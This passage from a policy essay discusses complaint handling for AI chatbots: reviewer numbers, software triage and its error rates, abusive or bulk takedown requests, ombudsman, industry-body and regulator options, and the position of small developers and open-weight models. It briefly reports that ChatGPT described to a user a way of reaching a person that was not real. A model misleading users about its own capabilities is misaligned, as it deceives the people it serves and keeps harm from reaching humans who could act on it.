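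OpenAI has found people to read conversations for other purposes. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that humans were reading users' prompts, some with sensitive personal information, to improve the company's models. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, put their number in the hundreds, roughly the number of reviewers in the calculation above. Judging a complaint takes more training and authority than rating a chatbot's answer, so the company could not simply reassign the contractors. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that reading complaints at this scale is impossible.

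Priorities also matter. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI hired thousands of people after ChatGPT's launch but did not at first search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

Disclosures under EU law may not show how many people moderate a chatbot's content. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official language, but the relevant article names only platforms, and the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. The DSA also covers only part of a chatbot company's work. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), for example, excludes the parts of Claude.ai that fall outside the DSA.

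### What software can decide

Software is most useful when the evidence is in the item itself. In November 2026 OpenAI released a tool that detects images of child sexual abuse, which it announced in OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. In a test on images uploaded to ChatGPT, the tool cut the number that people had to review by 48% while finding nearly as many abuse images, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). The share of reviewed images that showed abuse roughly doubled, which is what the arithmetic predicts:

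1 ÷ (1 − 0.48) ≈ 1.9

The tool sets the order in which people look at images, and people judge them. A complaint team could use software in the same way to find reports that mention immediate danger or to group complaints about the same medicine.

A false accusation is harder for software to detect, because nothing in the sentence shows that it is false. "She lost her registration in 2023" reads the same whether or not it is true of the childminder in question. Anthropic uses versions of Claude to detect violations of its usage policy as they happen, but a model that recognises threats or scams can't determine whether a sentence like this is accurate without reliable evidence about her.

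Language can affect triage too. OpenAI reported that its earlier moderation model had limited support for languages other than English. The replacement, released in September 2024, did better in 98% of the languages tested. A complaint system that used the older model might have missed urgent messages in Polish that it would have caught in English, even if its average accuracy looked good.

OpenAI says it sometimes finds that reported content breaks a different rule from the one the reporter chose, and that it acts on its own classification. This is sensible, because a complaint shouldn't fail because someone chose the wrong category. But OpenAI's published counts of reports use the category the reporter chose, so outsiders can't tell from them what its reviewers found.

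At this scale, even a small error rate affects many people. Suppose software closed 6,000 routine complaints a week and got 2% wrong. That would affect 120 people a week, or more than 6,000 a year. If a quarter of them asked for a human review, 90 wrong decisions a week would remain. The company would find those only by having people check a random sample of closed cases.

OpenAI said in its report on 2024 that a human agent reviewed appeals from people whose accounts it had terminated. Someone who says that ChatGPT caused a death in their family has at least as strong a claim to human review.

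Users also need a real way to reach a person, unlike the one ChatGPT described to Brooks. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) advises companies not to mislead users about what their products can do. A chatbot that receives a complaint should either send it to the complaints team and return a report number, or say that it can't and link to the form. Every automated decision should include a way to request a reviewer with the power to change it.

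Some complaints, including those involving deaths, serious injuries and threats, should go to a person even if nobody asks. A grieving family, for example, is unlikely to want to argue with the chatbot it blames.

### False and strategic complaints

If a company believes every complainant, it will end up deleting true statements. A politician might ask it to remove a real conviction from its chatbot's answers. A builder might pose as a rival and ask it to remove the rival's good reviews. A violent former partner might pose as the victim to obtain records of what the chatbot has said about her.

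Copyright notices are the best-measured example of such abuse. Under America's Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that promptly removes material after a valid notice is protected from liability for hosting it, so it has more reason to remove material than to examine the claim. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. They reported in 2016 that nearly 30% of the sampled requests were of questionable validity. In about one request in 25, the material did not match the work the sender claimed to own.

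Software has made such requests easier to produce. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com and Tumblr, reports in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that it received 838 unusable notices from one monitoring firm, Enforcity, in the second half of 2025. It says Enforcity sent large volumes of AI-generated notices about material Automattic did not host, and kept sending them after Automattic had repeatedly explained this. Automattic suspects that such firms are paid for each report, valid or not. At 45 minutes each, the 838 notices would take one reviewer 18 weeks.

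Bulk requests probably make up a smaller share of chatbot complaints, since most people harmed by an answer complain on their own behalf. But reputation-management firms could file complaints in bulk, and a language model can write a plausible one in seconds. Automattic says lawyers and private individuals have cited the DSA and the GDPR to demand the removal of allegedly defamatory posts.

Automattic usually tells the author of a disputed post about the complaint, so the author can defend the post. A chatbot's answer has no such author. The user who asked the question may not care about the result, and the developer loses little by suppressing a true sentence about a stranger. Suppression harms people who ask later, such as a customer checking whether a builder was convicted of fraud, and none of them knows that a complaint exists.

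Several safeguards follow:

- Reviewers should check serious complaints against court records or reliable reporting before making a block permanent. When a chatbot's answer relies on a news article, the publisher should get a chance to comment.
- The developer should correct a false detail and leave true ones. Someone wrongly described as convicted may still have faced trial.
- Auditors should sample accepted complaints as well as refused ones, because a company that accepts everything would otherwise look excellent.
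- The company should publish a record of what it changed about politicians and other powerful people. Publishing the false accusation itself would repeat the harm, so the entry could describe it generally.

The proof of identity a company requests should depend on the remedy. Anyone should be able to report that a chatbot has invented a murder, because the company can check the claim no matter who reports it. The company should require stronger proof before it releases conversations or pays compensation. Asking every complainant for a passport would create a store of sensitive documents and deter people who are already afraid from complaining.

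Software can flag suspicious complaints for a closer look but shouldn't reject them. Suppose 200 of 10,000 complaints are dishonest, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. It would flag 180 dishonest complaints and 490 honest ones, so almost three-quarters of the flagged complaints would be honest.

Penalties for abuse carry a similar risk. The DSA requires online platforms to suspend, after a warning, the processing of notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. OpenAI says it may act against people who misuse its complaints process in this way. Penalties should depend on whether the reports were baseless, not on how many someone sent. CCDH sent 20 reports from one account, but each concerned a different answer.

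### Who decides, and who pays

Some complainants will need someone outside the company to decide their case. The possible arrangements differ mainly in who pays and whether the company has to follow the decision.

| Decider | Who pays | Independence from the company | Whether the company must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | Low | By its own choice |
| Shared industry body | Member companies | Depends on who appoints and funds it | If members agree in advance |
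| Ombudsman created by law | Companies, through levies and case fees | High | Yes, if the complainant accepts the decision |
| EU dispute body | Platforms | Fairly high | No |
| Regulator | Taxpayers or an industry levy | High | Yes, unless a court overturns the order |

The company is the cheapest place to handle a complaint first because it has the records and can change the system the same day. Social media platforms often reverse their own decisions when users contest them, so internal review can produce results, although the company has a conflict of interest in judging its own product.

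A shared industry body would spread the cost and could serve people in many countries. In Britain, advertisers fund the Advertising Standards Authority mainly through a 0.1% levy on advertising spending, which a separate organisation collects so that the authority doesn't know who has paid what. The newspaper-funded Independent Press Standards Organisation, by contrast, can fine members up to £1 million but fined none in its first ten years. A body for AI would therefore need funding that companies can't withdraw after losing a case. Persuading companies to join may be harder, since no other company has joined Meta's Oversight Board.

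An **ombudsman** independently settles complaints against organisations. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is the clearest evidence that one can work at scale. It received more than 300,000 complaints in the financial year to March 2025 and upheld about a third of those it resolved. Customers can use it for free, usually after giving the firm eight weeks to answer their complaint. The ombudsman can order compensation, and its final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. The EU dispute bodies' records don't show whether people received compensation.

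Financial firms pay a levy and, after their first few cases each year, a fee for each case, which was £650 in 2025. If 2% of the 520,000 complaints a year in the earlier calculation went to an ombudsman on these terms, the fees would come to about £6.8 million. A rapid rise in complaints could still overwhelm the system. The ombudsman received about two million complaints in total about the sale of unsuitable payment protection insurance, and some customers waited more than two years for a decision.

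The fee gives companies a reason to settle small claims. A firm that owes a customer £400 saves money by paying before the case starts, which would have helped Moffatt. But defending a true sentence before an ombudsman would cost a developer £650, and deleting it would cost almost nothing. A fee for every case would therefore encourage the strategic complaints that the safeguards are meant to stop. The ombudsman could waive the fee when it finds a complaint plainly baseless, and raise most of its money through a levy based on the number of users.

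The financial complaints service mostly handles cases from a firm's customers and a few related groups, so a law that copied it for AI would have to explicitly allow complaints from non-users. The model is also less suited to political disputes. A public body that decides whether a chatbot may describe a minister as corrupt would have considerable power over political speech, so such cases belong in court.

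Platforms have to cover the costs of cases before EU dispute bodies, so the expense falls on the party that can reduce it by making better decisions. But when users choose the body and its income depends on the number of cases, it has some reason to favour complainants. If companies chose the body, it would have some reason to favour them instead. A regulator that assigns cases and sets fees could reduce both problems.

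Eder and colleagues report that User Rights, the Berlin body, rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received in 2025 as inadmissible, with about half of those rejections because the case fell outside the law's scope. Austria's RTR found that a complicated process for connecting with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases. A shared entry point that sends each complaint to the right place, with data connections that developers set up before they launch a product, would reduce both problems.

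Overall, 64.9% of the disputes User Rights handled ended in line with its recommendation, but the rate was far lower for Meta. Developers that want to cooperate may accept non-binding rulings, but complainants most need outside help when the developer doesn't want to cooperate.

Regulators can order changes that protect people who never complained. They are slower with individual cases. For example, noyb's complaints about ChatGPT have been pending for a long time. A regulator with a narrow task can be faster. Australia's eSafety Commissioner takes complaints about intimate images and can order a service to remove the images within 24 hours.

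The company would handle complaints first, an ombudsman would decide disputed claims for correction or compensation, and a regulator would investigate faults that affect many people. A shared industry body would be most useful in countries with neither an ombudsman nor a regulator. This system would add cost and require legislation, but few of the company's 10,000 weekly complaints should go beyond the first stage.

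### Small developers and models that anyone can run

A small developer has fewer complaints to read. Automattic's *Digital Services Act* promises that a human will review every report and every appeal against a moderation decision on Tumblr. Automattic reports receiving just over 100 notices of illegal content from the EU in the first half of 2025. At 45 minutes each, these would take one person a little over two weeks. Other reports from users add to the work, but the promise is much easier to keep than it would be for ChatGPT.

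Small developers have trouble with expertise and independence instead. A company of six people can't appoint a reviewer who never deals with the product team, and may have no one who can judge a medical complaint. The DSA exempts most platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover from its rules on internal appeals and outside dispute settlement. For AI, it would make more sense to give small companies access to a shared review panel and charge them according to their number of users.

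Many small companies build on another developer's model. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot invents a criminal record for a hotel owner. The agency can apologise and filter the answer, but only the developer can retrain the model. The agency should send the developer the test questions that reveal the fault, without the complainant's personal details where possible. It should also tell the hotel owner who is responsible for what, because otherwise each company may send the owner to the other.

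Models are harder to correct when people can download their weights, the numbers learned in training. Their developers can't see other people's conversations, add a filter to every copy or force anyone to install a new version. So a person harmed by an answer has to complain first to whoever runs the service that produced it. If someone ran the model privately to make fake nude images, the police or the site that displays the images may be able to help more than the developer.

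The developer can still fix its next version, publish a notice describing the fault, and release tests that operators can run on their own copies. Developers of ordinary software already warn users about security flaws in a similar way. The notice should describe the pattern, such as confusing people who share a surname, without repeating the accusation against the person who reported the fault.

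Websites that distribute models can also act, though their reach is limited. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people in May 2025. 404 Media reported that summer that users had then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face.

Open weights make a complaint easier to investigate because a reviewer can download the version that produced the answer and test it without waiting for the developer to cooperate. The result can still depend on the operator's instructions, settings and web search results, so the operator has to save those when the complaint arrives.
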